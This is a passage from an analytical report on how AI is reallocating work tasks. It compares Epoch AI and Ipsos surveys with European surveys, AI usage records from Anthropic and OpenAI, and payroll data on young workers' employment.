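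The words "or their team" allow several people to report the same change. If a team of five stops paying a freelancer to keep its records, all five can truthfully say yes, although only one person lost the work. Conversely, a business owner who replaces five freelancers counts once. The 20% is therefore the share of workers who have seen such a change around them, not a count of the people who lost tasks.

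### Two different "one in five" figures

The July headline can accurately refer to one in five workers because Epoch AI asked all employed adults, including those who never use AI. This does not make the spring news articles about the March result correct, since their figure was about workers' own tasks.

| | March survey | July survey |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Employed people who had used AI in the past week | All employed adults |
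| Who used to do the work | The respondent | A coworker or contractor |
| How much AI does now | "Parts of your job" | All or nearly all of a task |
| Which work counts | Anything in the job | Ten listed tasks |
| Share saying yes | 20% | 20% |

In March, the marketer who used to request web pages from a developer would have reported only task creation. In July, he could say that AI now does work he used to delegate, as long as he counts building a web page as designing software. The July question picks up some of the shifts of work from one person to another that the March survey recorded only as new tasks.

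The investment analyst with the 40 company reports would give the opposite answers. In March, she could say that AI does part of her job, but in July she would say no to the delegation question because she used to read the reports herself. Her answers would still count in the July results on how much of a task AI performs. But those results measure how people and AI divide a task now, so they would be the same if AI had done most of the reading since her first day.

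The two surveys do not show a trend even when converted to the same base, because they measured different changes and a worker can experience either one without the other. The March answers imply that about 11% to 12% of all employed adults had handed part of their own job to AI, and July's figure was 20%. The two surveys could have produced the same gap if they had been taken on the same day.

Even the surveys' figures for AI use at work are not directly comparable. In its analysis of who pays for workers' AI tools, Epoch AI counts 469 of the 1,103 July respondents, or 43%, as having used AI at least partly for work in the past seven days. In March, work users made up about 29% to 30% of employed people, but the definition was narrower. Someone who asked a chatbot one question about work and twenty about a vacation would count in July but not in March.

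The weighting differs too, though this probably matters much less than the change of question. In March, Ipsos also adjusted the sample for party identification and 2024 vote choice, which are missing from its list of weighting variables for July.

### How much of each task AI does

Most workers who use AI for a task still do much of it themselves. Among people who design computer systems or software, 10% have AI do most or all of the work. The share is below 7% for each of the other tasks. Since 57% of the software designers use AI, roughly one in six of these users leaves most or all of the work to it.

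In the table above, the share of people who use AI for a task their job involves is below half for every task except software design. In a separate survey, Bick and colleagues also found that, for most tasks, fewer than half of workers had adopted generative AI.

Workers usually stayed involved by editing the AI's output. Epoch AI reports that they used 66% of outputs unchanged or with only minor edits. Only 6% were unchanged, so about 60% had minor edits. Workers made more extensive revisions to another 27%, and did major rework on or mostly redid 5%.

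Light editing could mean that the output was good, as Epoch AI suggests, but it is not a direct measure of quality. Workers may fix one typo in a weak summary and pass it on because they are in a hurry, or carefully rewrite an acceptable draft to suit a particular client. Epoch AI did not compare the outputs with what a coworker or contractor would have produced.

### Time saved and time added

Workers reported that a task took less time in 37% of cases when AI did part of it, and in 53% when AI did most or all of it. These are percentages of tasks, so someone who uses AI for six tasks contributes six answers. Epoch AI groups answers by worker when calculating confidence intervals, because six answers from one person provide less information than one answer each from six people. The 53% figure is less certain because AI rarely does most or all of a task.

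Epoch AI offers three possible explanations for the difference between 37% and 53%:

- Handing AI a larger share of the work may save time. If AI writes a whole report instead of only the introduction, less writing is left for the worker.
- People who want to save time may give AI more of the work. A worker facing a deadline might leave an entire report to AI and also spend less time checking it than usual.
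- AI may handle some tasks particularly well. Workers would then give it more of those tasks and also save more time on them, even if a larger share of the work would not save time elsewhere.

The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, because each worker chose how much to leave to AI. An experiment could, by randomly assigning workers to use AI for either part or nearly all of the same task. If the third explanation is right, telling staff to leave more of every task to AI might save a company little time, because workers had already picked the tasks that suit AI.

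About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before, whether AI did part of the task or most of it. Nearly half of the tasks that AI partly did, and about 30% of those it mostly did, had no reported change in how long they took.

Writing instructions and checking answers can take more time than AI saves. But Epoch AI points out that people may also spend longer on a task because AI lets them do more of it or do it better. The analyst might read summaries of 80 companies instead of 40 and spend more hours in total. She would then report that the task takes longer, although she gets more done.

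Epoch AI found no consistent relationship between how much workers edited and whether they saved time, although heavy editing might be expected to make tasks take longer. The published results also do not show how much time people saved, so five minutes saved on a monthly table counts as much as a day saved on a report. By contrast, *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) measured savings in hours per week.

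### Reallocated tasks and automated jobs

Epoch AI concludes that tasks are moving between people and AI, and that the results do not point to "the wholesale automation of jobs". The evidence that tasks are moving is fairly strong. Workers reported shifts for all ten tasks, and they usually kept part of the work and edited what AI produced.

The second part is harder to establish with a survey of employed people. If a company dismissed its only record-keeper because AI could do her work, her former colleagues could report the change in July, but their answers would be the same if she had moved to another task. The results make it unlikely that AI was doing most of the work in a large share of the remaining knowledge jobs, but they cannot show how many jobs had already disappeared.

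The delegation question still comes closer to measuring demand for labor than the March questions did. When AI reads a document that a worker used to read, the employer pays the same salary and may get other work from that person. When AI replaces a contractor, the company usually stops paying the contractor. Epoch AI's report does not say how many of the 20% were thinking of a contractor and how many of a coworker, who may have moved on to other work.

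### The August and October waves

AI use was rising quickly while these surveys took place. Edelman reports that near-daily use rose from 8% of adults in March to 19% in August. That increase is too large to be due to chance, since even with only 1,000 respondents in August, the margin of error for the 19% would be about 2.4 points.

Frequent use is not always heavy use, since someone can ask a chatbot one quick question every day. But the rise means the March results describe an early stage, when near-daily use was still uncommon.

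The October wave cannot extend this comparison directly. Epoch AI and Ipsos surveyed 2,015 adults from October 9 to 11, and the highest answer for days of use was now "5 or more days", which combines people who use AI on five days with those who use it every day. Researchers could calculate the March share for five or more days from the individual answers Epoch AI offers for download, and compare it with the October share.

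For October, Epoch AI also replaced "past week", which some people may understand as the current calendar week, with "past 7 days". It combined the separate questions about who paid for each AI service used at work into one overall question.

The October definition of an "AI service" as a consumer product would also give the accounts clerk a clear reason not to count the overnight invoice system. This makes the answers easier to interpret, but a difference from March could come from the definition rather than from a change at work.

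### Whether a later wave repeats the March questions

The published results from later waves do not include a second measurement of the two March questions. Epoch AI's research list, *AI adoption and use*, also includes polls from June and September, but those were about cyber incidents.

The October wave, the first of the monthly tracker, included questions for employed AI users, the group that answered the March questions on task replacement and task creation. The tracker's documentation does not specify whether those two questions are among the core questions it will repeat. If they are, October could serve as a new starting point, with the same definitions in every later wave.

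A single repeat of the survey would detect only fairly large changes. If about 719 employed AI users answered again, the share reporting task replacement would have to move from 20% to about 24% to be statistically significant at the 95% level, and the share reporting task creation from 15% to about 19%. Comparing three combined monthly waves with another three would reduce the detectable change in task replacement to about 2.4 points, if each wave had a similar number of employed AI users. The tracker could therefore show a trend over half a year much more reliably than a change from one month to the next.

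## What other surveys of workers found

In the March survey, more workers reported losing tasks to AI than starting new ones. In two large European surveys from 2024, new tasks were more common than lost ones, but the questions were so different that all three results could be right. Other surveys suggest that AI saves roughly 2% of all working hours in the United States, and that a small share of workers gets most of the savings.

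### The OECD's survey before ChatGPT

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed workers and employers about AI in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The survey covered 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in manufacturing and finance in seven countries, including the United States, Germany and Canada. *The impact of AI on the workplace*, an OECD working paper by Lane, Williams and Broecke, found that workers and employers were generally very positive about AI's effects on performance and working conditions, though there were also concerns about job loss.

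The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and jobs* (2023) concludes that the creation of new tasks was prominent at that early stage and may help explain why AI had had little effect on employment. It also gives less encouraging explanations. Few firms used AI yet, and those that did may have preferred to wait for people to retire or quit instead of laying them off.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. In early 2022, a bank employee might have worked with software that flagged suspicious payments but could not have asked a chatbot to write a report. The OECD surveyed employers and workers again in 2026, and its December brief on the results covers jobs and hiring.

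### Lost and new tasks in Europe

The closest match to the two March questions comes from the EU agency Cedefop. Between February and May 2024, it surveyed 5,342 employees aged 16 to 64 in 11 EU countries. Like Ipsos, it used online panels based on random sampling, but it left out the self-employed. Cedefop's *Artificial Intelligence in EU Workplaces* (2024) reports that among people who used AI to do their job, 30% had lost some tasks and 41% had to do some new ones.

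An 11-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if only 500 of the respondents used AI themselves and nobody reported both changes, McNemar's test would give a $z$ of about 2.9.

Respondents most often said that AI let them do their tasks faster (68%), an effect the March survey did not cover. According to Pouliakas and Becuwe's presentation of the results, *AI and the EU skilling challenge*, 17% had less control over their tasks.

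Cedefop found that 28% of workers either used AI in their job or had co-workers who did. The share who used AI themselves can't be higher than that, so at most about 8% of all employees had lost tasks through their own use of AI, and at most about 11% had gained some. The March answers imply that 11% to 12% of employed American adults had lost tasks and 8% to 9% had gained some.

Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, also asked about both changes in its *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*, which is based on 36,644 face-to-face interviews in 35 countries. Eurofound's *A new world of work* reports that 43% of workers in the EU said technology had created new tasks in their job to a large extent or to some extent, and 31% said it had removed tasks.

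These questions were about technology in general, so a nurse whose hospital switched from paper to electronic records could have answered yes to both without ever using AI. Only 12% of workers used generative AI, so at least 31% of all workers must have reported new tasks without using it.

Eurofound concludes that "technology creates more tasks than it removes", but its figures, like those from March, are counts of workers, not tasks. New tasks can also be unwelcome. The nurse, for example, may now spend an extra hour typing every day. Eurofound's *Four decades of data reveal a European workforce transformed beyond recognition* interprets similar figures as a sign that work is becoming more intense.

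### What the new tasks were in Denmark

The March survey did not record which new tasks people had in mind, but a Danish survey did. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) worked with Denmark's statistics office to survey people in 11 occupations for which chatbots are especially useful, such as journalists, teachers, accountants and software developers. They invited 115,000 workers in November and December 2024, and about 25,000 completed the questionnaire. They could also link the answers to official records of pay and working hours.

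Respondents were asked, "Do you find that AI chatbots have increased your workload?" They could answer no, or say that they had more of the same tasks or new types of tasks. About 8% of chatbot users whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots reported new types of tasks. The share was 17% to 18% where employers encouraged chatbot use, provided a company chatbot or offered training.

The 15% from the March survey falls between these figures, but the Danish question is about workload. Someone who swapped an old task for a new one could report no increase in workload. The difference between workplaces also does not prove that employers' efforts created the new tasks, because an employer that already plans to reorganize jobs may be more likely to offer training.

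Humlum and Vestergaard sorted people's descriptions of their new tasks into categories. About 42% of the AI-related tasks involved producing something with AI, such as drafts, ideas or data analysis. Another 35% involved checking AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and about 26% involved fitting AI into the workplace. Legal professionals wrote rules for using AI, for example, and many teachers tried to detect homework written by AI.

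Epoch AI's example of task creation, a data analysis by someone who can't code, belongs to the first category. If American workers are similar, many of the 15% may be checking what AI has written or helping colleagues use it. These tasks exist only because of AI, but they add less to what a worker can do than a new skill would.

AI also made work for people who did not use it. About 4% of the Danish workers who had never used a chatbot reported a larger workload because of chatbots, as did 10% of the teachers among them. The March results leave out nonusers such as a teacher who checks student essays for AI writing. If 4% of employed nonusers in the March sample had started new tasks because of AI, the estimate for all employed adults would rise from 8% or 9% to about 10%. The actual increase is probably smaller, because the Danish occupations are unusually exposed to AI and the 4% includes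 people who only had more of their usual work.

The Danish questionnaire had no question about lost tasks, but it included one about what workers would do if a chatbot saved time on a task. Among chatbot users, 85% said they would spend the time on other tasks, and fewer than 10% chose more breaks or leisure. Humlum and Vestergaard describe these answers as what workers do with their time, although the question was about what they expected to do.

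### Why the surveys differ on which change is more common

| Survey | Base | Cause named in the question | Lost tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI and Ipsos, March 2026 | Employed people in the US who had used AI in the past week | AI services | 20% | 15% |
| Epoch AI and Ipsos, March 2026 | Those who had used AI at least as much for work as for personal purposes | AI services | 27% | 21% |
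| Cedefop, February to May 2024 | Employees in 11 EU countries who used AI to do their job | AI technologies | 30% | 41% |
| Eurofound, 2024 | All workers in the EU | Technology of any kind | 31% | 43% |
| Humlum and Vestergaard, November to December 2024 | Chatbot users in 11 Danish occupations | AI chatbots | Not asked | 8% without employer support, 17% to 18% with it |

Of the surveys in the table that covered both changes, only the American one found replacement more common than creation. Its higher figures, for people who used AI for work, are the best comparison with Cedefop's, because Cedefop's respondents also used AI for their jobs. Similar shares reported losing tasks (27% in the American survey and 30% in Cedefop's), but only 21% in the American survey reported new tasks, compared with 41% in Cedefop's.

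The wording could explain much of that difference. Pouliakas and Becuwe summarize Cedefop's answer as doing "some new or different tasks", which is easier to agree with than having started new tasks that would not have happened without AI. A worker can agree if a task has merely changed, and does not have to imagine the job without AI.

The wording on lost tasks also differs. Cedefop counted people who no longer do some tasks at all, while in March it was enough that AI did "parts of your job". The same change in a job could therefore count as replacement in March and as creation in Cedefop's survey. In March, the investment analyst who reads AI summaries of most company reports would probably say yes to task replacement and might not think of checking the summaries as a new task. In Cedefop's survey, she could say that she still reads reports, so she has not lost that task, and that checking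 summaries is a different task.

The type of AI may also matter. Most services in the March questionnaire were chatbots and assistants that people can start using on their own. Cedefop's "AI technologies" could include a system that an employer installs for a whole department, and someone has to feed it data and correct its mistakes. The Danish results fit this explanation, since new tasks were about twice as common where employers promoted chatbots.

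The surveys were also about two years apart, and AI improved a great deal between them, so new tasks may really have been more common in 2024 and lost tasks more common in 2026. But Cedefop's survey was in Europe and Epoch AI's was in the United States, so a change over time is only one of several explanations. A researcher could test the effect of wording by giving Cedefop's questions to a random half of a sample and the March questions to the other half.

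### How many hours AI saves

None of these results shows how much work AI has taken over. Several American surveys from 2026 asked about hours, but they define AI users differently, so their figures for AI use at work need explaining first.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* reports that 55% of workers had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks. In a Gallup survey a month earlier, half of employees used AI in their role at least a few times a year. Lazer and colleagues at Northeastern University found that 45% of workers used it at least monthly. In the Census Bureau's survey, 70% of the workers who had used AI on the job, or about 39% of all workers, had done so in the past week. Epoch AI's work users, a more narrowly defined group, were 29% to 30% of employed people in March. These figures are compatible, since the share mostly falls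 as the period gets shorter or the definition gets stricter.

In March 2026, the same month as the Epoch AI survey, the Census Bureau asked people who had used AI at work in the past week how many more hours they would have needed without it. The bureau used a broad definition of AI that includes voice recognition and virtual agents.

- 10% said AI had saved no time, and 3% said it had made their work take longer.
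- 25% had saved less than an hour.
- 31% had saved one to two hours.
- 15% had saved three to four hours.
- 15% had saved more than four hours.

These answers allow a rough estimate of the average. Suppose people in the lowest group with any savings saved half an hour, those in the next two groups 1.5 and 3.5 hours, and those in the top group six hours, while the 3% lost an hour each:

$$0.25 \times 0.5 + 0.31 \times 1.5 + 0.15 \times 3.5 + 0.15 \times 6 - 0.03 \times 1 \approx 2.0$$

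The average user would then have saved about two hours that week. Averaged over all workers, including the 61% who had not used AI at work, this is about 46 minutes each, or 2% of a 38-hour week. If the top group saved ten hours on average instead of six, the saving would be 2.6%.

Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, a series of surveys that Bick and Blandin run with colleagues, gives almost the same figure as the Census estimate. It covers only generative AI and people aged 18 to 64. In August 2026, it put the time saved at 2.1% of all work hours. About 40.5% of employed respondents used generative AI for work, so if they work average hours, each saved about two hours a week. The close match is partly luck, because the surveys covered different groups and months and defined AI differently.

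According to the tracker, workers spent 5.3% of all work hours using generative AI. The average user worked with AI for about five hours a week and saved about two, so work that would have taken about seven hours without AI still took about five hours of the user's time.

Saved hours can understate or overstate task replacement. If AI writes a report that used to take a worker three hours, and the worker spends an hour on instructions and corrections, AI has taken over three hours of writing but saved only two. A secretary who writes letters faster because AI suggests phrases saves time without handing over any task.

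The 2.1%, or about 48 minutes a week averaged over all workers, still puts a rough limit on how much time the workers in the March survey could have saved. If all of that time went to the 11% to 12% of employed adults who would report task replacement, each would save about seven hours a week. Their real average must be lower, since many other workers also save time by using AI.

### Most of the savings go to a few workers

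The time saved varies widely around the average of two hours per user. Lazer and colleagues surveyed 38,375 adults between June and August 2026, of whom 20,275 were workers, including self-employed people and gig workers. A third of the workers used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. The 9% who said it saved them eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved.

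The March figure of 20% and the hours saved could therefore change very differently. If AI took over small tasks from many more people, the 20% could double while the hours barely changed. The hours alone could double if the heaviest users handed more of their work to AI.

The Northeastern figures imply larger total savings than the tracker does. If 9% of workers save at least eight hours and another 24% save at least one hour, the average is at least 0.96 hours per worker, or 2.5% of a 38-hour week. The true figure would be higher because many people save more than these minimums. Part of the difference may arise because Northeastern did not select its online respondents at random and may have reached too many AI enthusiasts.

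Reported time savings vary widely with education. Among all workers, 59% of those with a graduate degree said AI saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 20% of high school graduates. Much of this gap comes from differences in AI use. About 74% of workers with a graduate degree use AI at least monthly, compared with 30% of high school graduates. Among those users, the gap in time savings is much smaller, with about 80% of graduate degree holders and 67% of high school graduates saying they save at least an hour a week.

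The share of workers who saved time also varied by industry, from 74% in information and technology to 26% in health care and 20% in hospitality. Users with formal training from their employer were more likely to save time than other users (83% compared with 67%), though employers may give training to the people whose work suits AI best.

Workers do not necessarily keep the time AI saves them. Where almost everyone used AI, 66% of workers said their employer had expected more work from them since AI became available, compared with 25% where only a few people used it. The investment analyst may therefore work as many hours as before.

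### How much of a job is done with AI

In September 2025, Pew Research Center asked workers "how much of your work is done with AI?", a simpler measure than hours. Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 178* reports the answers alongside those from October 2024. Both sets of answers cover employed adults with one job or a main job, but people who had not heard of AI in the workplace were not asked the question.

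| Answer | October 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All or most | 2% | 2% |
| Some | 14% | 19% |
| Not much | 24% | 27% |
| None | 40% | 38% |
| Not sure | 3% | 3% |
| Had not heard of AI use at work | 17% | 12% |

About 21% of workers therefore did at least some of their work with AI, up from 16% a year earlier. This figure is easy to confuse with the March result, which was also about one in five, but work done "with AI" includes work that people still do themselves with AI's help.

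Pew's 2% could be consistent with Northeastern's finding that 9% of workers save at least eight hours a week. Eight hours is a fifth of a full-time job, so many of these workers could truthfully tell Pew that "some" of their work is done with AI. The Northeastern survey also took place almost a year later, after AI use had grown.

Many workers thought AI could do more of their work than they were using it for. Among those who had heard of AI at work and used it for no more than some of their job, 52% said that AI could do at least some of their work, up from 46% in 2024. They were judging what is possible, and some may never hand the work over.

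### Changes in workplaces that adopted AI

If AI saved employers large amounts of labor, staffing should start to change in the workplaces that use it. Gallup asked 23,717 American employees about this in February 2026. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* compares the 41% who said their organization had adopted AI with other employees.

Where the organization had adopted AI, 34% of employees said it was hiring and expanding, and 23% said it was letting people go and shrinking. In other organizations, the figures were 28% and 16%. Employees at organizations with AI thus reported both more growth and more cuts, but the gap between the two was about the same (11 points, versus 12 elsewhere). They were also more likely to report disruptive change over the past year (27% versus 17%).

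The largest employers were an exception. In organizations with at least 10,000 people that had adopted AI, 33% of employees reported staff cuts and 30% reported growth. In equally large organizations without AI, 23% reported cuts and 36% reported growth. AI may have contributed to the difference, but employees were describing staffing changes of any cause. Large technology companies, for example, might adopt AI early but cut jobs for other reasons, such as earlier overhiring.

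Gallup's results also suggest that AI had changed tasks more than it had changed how organizations work. In workplaces that had adopted AI, 65% of employees said it had improved their productivity and efficiency, but only about one in ten strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. This is consistent with the March survey, which found mostly light use.

Employers report similar results. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* (2026) reports that in the new OECD survey, 39% of employers using AI had increased their staff over the past year and 11% had reduced it. More than 70% did not expect AI to lead to job cuts. The first two figures include hiring and firing for any reason, and growing companies may be more likely to buy AI.

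The OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, which covers 14 countries, reports that few firms considered AI a major reason for reducing staff and finds no sign of widespread job losses from AI so far. But it identifies a larger risk for people early in their careers, low-skilled workers and employees of large companies. Gallup also found more cuts than growth at large companies.

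## What records of AI use and employment data show

AI companies record what people ask their chatbots to do, and payroll companies record who has a job. Unlike the March survey, these records don't depend on workers' memory. The chat records show that people often hand whole tasks to AI and often ask for help with work that usually belongs to another occupation. The payroll records show that employment has fallen among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, but not among their older colleagues.

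### Automation and augmentation in Claude conversations

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, analyzes samples of conversations with Claude for a series of reports called the Economic Index. Software sorts the conversations by how the user and Claude divide the work. In the June report, Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automation if the user asks Claude to complete a task and adds little or nothing. The user may give a single instruction, such as to translate a document, or work in a feedback loop, such as having Claude edit an email and then asking for a more casual version. Anthropic explained in an earlier report that augmentation covers conversations in which the user learns something, works through a task in several rounds or gets feedback.

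In the September 2025 report, automation accounted for 49% of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and augmentation for 47%. For November 2025, Anthropic (2026) reported 52% augmentation and 45% automation. The trade news site PPC Land reported that augmentation rose again, to 53%, in February 2026. Automation was more common among businesses that connect Claude directly to their own software.

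These figures do not necessarily contradict the March survey, in which more people reported task replacement than task creation, because Anthropic's categories describe how a person and Claude work together now, whatever the person did before. If an office worker asks Claude to translate a letter, the conversation counts as automation. Until last year, she may have translated such letters herself, sent them to an agency or left them unread. AI has taken over part of her job only in the first case, but the chat record looks the same in all three.

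The shares also include personal conversations. In Anthropic's June report, about 35% of chats on weekdays and almost half on weekends were personal. Each conversation counts once, so someone who opens ten chats a day affects the shares far more than someone who opens one a week.

The choice of product also affects the balance. The typical chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 exchanges. In Claude Code, a tool that can work on its own for hours, the typical session that produced one had a single human prompt. If writers move from chat to Claude Code, automation will rise even if they publish the same articles.

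Anthropic also linked about 9,700 people's usage records to their survey answers. Of these people, 86% said AI had made their work faster, and 82% said it had expanded the scope of their work, which is the closest of these answers to task creation. A smaller share, 27%, said AI saved them money on services they would otherwise have bought, which resembles the delegated work in Epoch AI's July survey.

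The 82% is more than five times the 15% in the March survey, but the respondents were very different. Anthropic included only people with at least five Claude sessions within a few weeks. About 30% of them worked in computer or mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of American workers. A broader scope could also mean more work of a familiar kind.

The people whose use of Claude was most automated were also the most optimistic about AI's effect on their pay and job security over the next year. Anthropic could not rule out that enthusiasts are more willing to hand over whole tasks. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people who let AI do part of their job feel threatened by it.

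### Tasks from other occupations

The closest match to task creation in records of AI use comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) analyzed more than 800,000 work-related messages from American users who had given their role when they signed up for a business account. The users worked in eight fields, including design, finance, law and marketing.

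ChatGPT matched each message to a work activity in the O*NET database, and the researchers compared that activity with the sender's occupation. They sorted the messages into three groups:

- 61.5% were generic, such as writing emails or scheduling meetings.
- 21.8% concerned tasks from the sender's own occupation.
- 16.8% concerned tasks historically associated with another occupation.

Leaving out the generic messages makes the last group look much larger:

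$$\frac{16.8}{16.8 + 21.8} \approx 43.5\%$$

Both figures are correct, but the 43.5% is a share of a subset that makes up fewer than four in ten messages. Axios' *Workers are crossing job boundaries with AI, OpenAI research shows* (2026) uses the higher figure and quotes OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, who thinks the boundaries between jobs are probably already becoming more flexible.

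Chin and Richmond give the example of a marketer who once had to wait for a web developer and can now fix a website or write a simple script. Our invented marketer, who writes code for web pages, fits this description. Marketing tasks made up 8.9% of messages from people in other fields, and engineering tasks made up 7.4%. Among moderate users, tasks from other occupations made up a larger share of messages in business accounts with two to five seats (18.9%) than in those with more than 100 (16.3%), possibly because people in small firms have no specialist to ask.

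In September, OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) followed up on whether people keep doing these tasks. The study covered more than 1.5 million messages from April to July 2026 and tracked about 6,200 workers over time, according to a Chinese news report, 财联社's *OpenAI最新研究：打工“牛马”用上AI 工作不知不觉变多了？* (2026).

Workers who used ChatGPT for a particular task from another occupation in one month had a 23.6% chance of using it for the same task the next month. That was almost three times the 8.4% chance for similar workers with no record of the task in the first month.

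Some tasks recurred much more often than others.

| Task from another occupation | Workers who used ChatGPT for it again the month after first doing so |
|---|---|
| Communicating with customers | 54.1% |
| Writing advertising or promotional copy | 44.2% |
| Creating marketing materials | 37.3% |
| Explaining financial information to customers | 15.0% |
| Presenting business information | 14.9% |
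| Legal research | 9.9% |

This order may reflect risk, since a clumsy advertisement usually does less harm than a legal mistake. It may also reflect how often different occupations need each task. A small company may message customers every week but need legal research only when it signs a lease.

Some of these tasks may not be new to the worker. A salesperson at a small firm may have written its advertisements for ten years and now use ChatGPT to write them every month. OpenAI would count this as a recurring task from another occupation, but the salesperson should answer no to the March question on task creation. In the July report, the most common customer service task among marketers was discussing goods or services with customers, which many marketers surely did before ChatGPT.

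The tracked workers also spent a growing share of their AI use on tasks from other occupations that they had tried before, from 13.1% in April to 25.9% in July. Some increase would be likely even if nobody changed their habits, because the list of tasks a worker has already tried grows every month.

The phrasing of requests suggests that people mostly wanted a finished result. Messages about other occupations' tasks were about 20 characters shorter on average and more often contained examples and background. OpenAI's researchers describe this as borrowing expertise. Such a request could count as automation in Anthropic's reports, because Claude would do the whole task, and as task creation in the March survey, because the worker had never done it before.

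OpenAI's records therefore support the idea that people use AI to do tasks outside their usual work, but they do not confirm the 15% figure because they do not show whether the worker would have done the task without AI, or who did it before. Chin and Richmond leave open whether this kind of use will lead to lasting changes in people's responsibilities.

### What chat records leave out

Bick and colleagues doubt that software can reliably match a chat to a task. O*NET describes a task by both the activity and its purpose, so the same activity belongs to different tasks in different occupations. When a lawyer asks ChatGPT to tighten a paragraph, the task is drafting a legal document, but software that sees only the text is likely to classify it as editing.

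In an earlier OpenAI study, more than 15% of chats were classified as editing written materials or documents, a task O*NET lists only for occupations that employ 2.4% of workers. Bick and colleagues found similar problems in data from Anthropic and Microsoft. They found that the ten most common tasks accounted for 46% to 61% of AI use in the chat records, but only 22% in their own survey.

Their survey starts with the worker's occupation, then shows the ten most important tasks for it and asks which ones the worker regularly does and which of those AI helps with. This avoids guessing a person's job from a conversation, but it depends on self-reports and cannot separate tasks AI has taken over from tasks it only assists with.

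OpenAI's newer reports partly avoid the objection, because the researchers know each user's occupation and exclude generic messages. But ChatGPT still assigns each message to a task based on its content, and the researchers compare that task with the user's occupation afterward. If a financial analyst asks for help with a spreadsheet formula, ChatGPT might classify the message as designing computer applications, a category that Bick and colleagues found to be overused, and ordinary finance work would be counted as engineering. About a fifth of the occupation-specific messages from finance users matched engineering tasks, and some of these matches may be such errors.

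Chat records also exclude people who don't use AI. Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow" because AI is used in many occupations, but usually by only a minority of the workers who do a given task. Predictions of which tasks AI could affect explain only 7% to 44% of the differences in adoption between tasks. Clerical workers, for example, use AI less than predicted, perhaps because of data privacy rules or limited technical skills.

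Anthropic and OpenAI also have a commercial interest in the results. Employers are more likely to buy AI if it makes their staff more versatile, and the public is more likely to accept it if it does not destroy jobs. Both companies choose what to study and publish, and they control the conversations, so outsiders cannot repeat the full analysis. They have still published some unflattering results, and Anthropic reported that automation had overtaken augmentation in 2025.

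*The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, examines the use of OpenAI's agent Codex. Most of them work for OpenAI, and two academics among them were its paid contractors. They found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold. In the March survey, only 9% of AI users had ever used an agent, so people may now be giving AI much larger tasks than the respondents had in mind.

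### Fewer young workers in exposed occupations

If AI takes over enough tasks, employers may need fewer people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) looked for signs of this in monthly records from ADP, the largest US provider of payroll software. The records cover millions of workers at tens of thousands of firms through September 2025.

Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, including software development and customer service, fell by 16% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations was stable or grew.

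The 16% is a relative decline, not the share of these young people who lost their jobs. Suppose a group of firms employs 100 young people in exposed occupations and 100 in other occupations. If the exposed group shrinks to 88 while the other grows to 105, the exposed group is about 16% smaller than if it had grown at the same rate as the other. The actual number of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by 6% from late 2022 to September 2025, while the number of older workers there rose by 6–9%.

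To test whether the decline came from technology companies cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared young workers who were more and less exposed to AI within the same firm in the same month. A company with falling sales would probably hire fewer people of both kinds, so falling sales could not easily explain a gap between them. The decline also remained when they left out technology firms and occupations that people can do remotely.

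Brynjolfsson and colleagues then used records of Claude conversations to separate occupations in which AI mostly automates work from those in which it mostly augments work. Young people's employment fell in the first group and grew in the second. This is the most direct evidence that the distinction matters for jobs, but it depends on the kind of chat classification that Bick and colleagues criticize. They list a 2026 paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues among the studies whose measures of AI exposure are probably inaccurate because of it. If so, the automation result is less certain than the general decline, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues found with established exposure measures.

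They found little difference in pay, and they caution that factors other than AI may have contributed to the decline. The data also end six months before the March survey, before the use of agents grew rapidly.

The number of workers in this age group can fall without any layoffs. Most people who were 22 to 25 in late 2022 had turned 26 by September 2025 and left the group, so the number depends mainly on how many young people employers hire to replace them. If a software company keeps all its developers but recruits fewer graduates each year, its payroll records will show fewer young developers and a stable number of older ones, the pattern Brynjolfsson and colleagues found.

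The March survey would miss most of this. A graduate who can't find work as a developer is either unemployed, and so not asked, or in another job that AI may not have changed. An experienced developer at the company might report task replacement, but could also say no if the simple coding AI now does would have gone to a new recruit.

### Job losses and new jobs nationwide

Dixon found that 3% of employed Americans said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, while 6% said they had gotten a job that did not exist before AI, such as labeling data for AI systems. Another 9% reported an AI-related promotion or other advancement.

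The 3% is about 38 of the 1,250 people surveyed. Because respondents came from the polling company YouGov's panel of volunteers, careless answers could account for a substantial part of such a small group, making the figure too high. The survey also left out anyone still looking for work, which could make it too low. But the figure would have to be wrong by a very large factor to support the idea that AI had already displaced a fifth of workers.

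Although the 6% is twice as high as the other figure, AI has not necessarily created twice as many jobs as it has destroyed. Someone who moved from an ordinary programming job to a new AI role counts toward the 6% even if the employer then closed the old position. The question on lost jobs also leaves out people whom employers would have hired without AI.

Dixon says his results agree with the Yale Budget Lab's tracking of the American labor market and with research from Denmark, neither of which has found widespread effects of AI on jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in Denmark's official records for any of the 11 occupations they surveyed. Many of the same workers had reported new tasks, so a job can change without any visible effect on earnings or hours.

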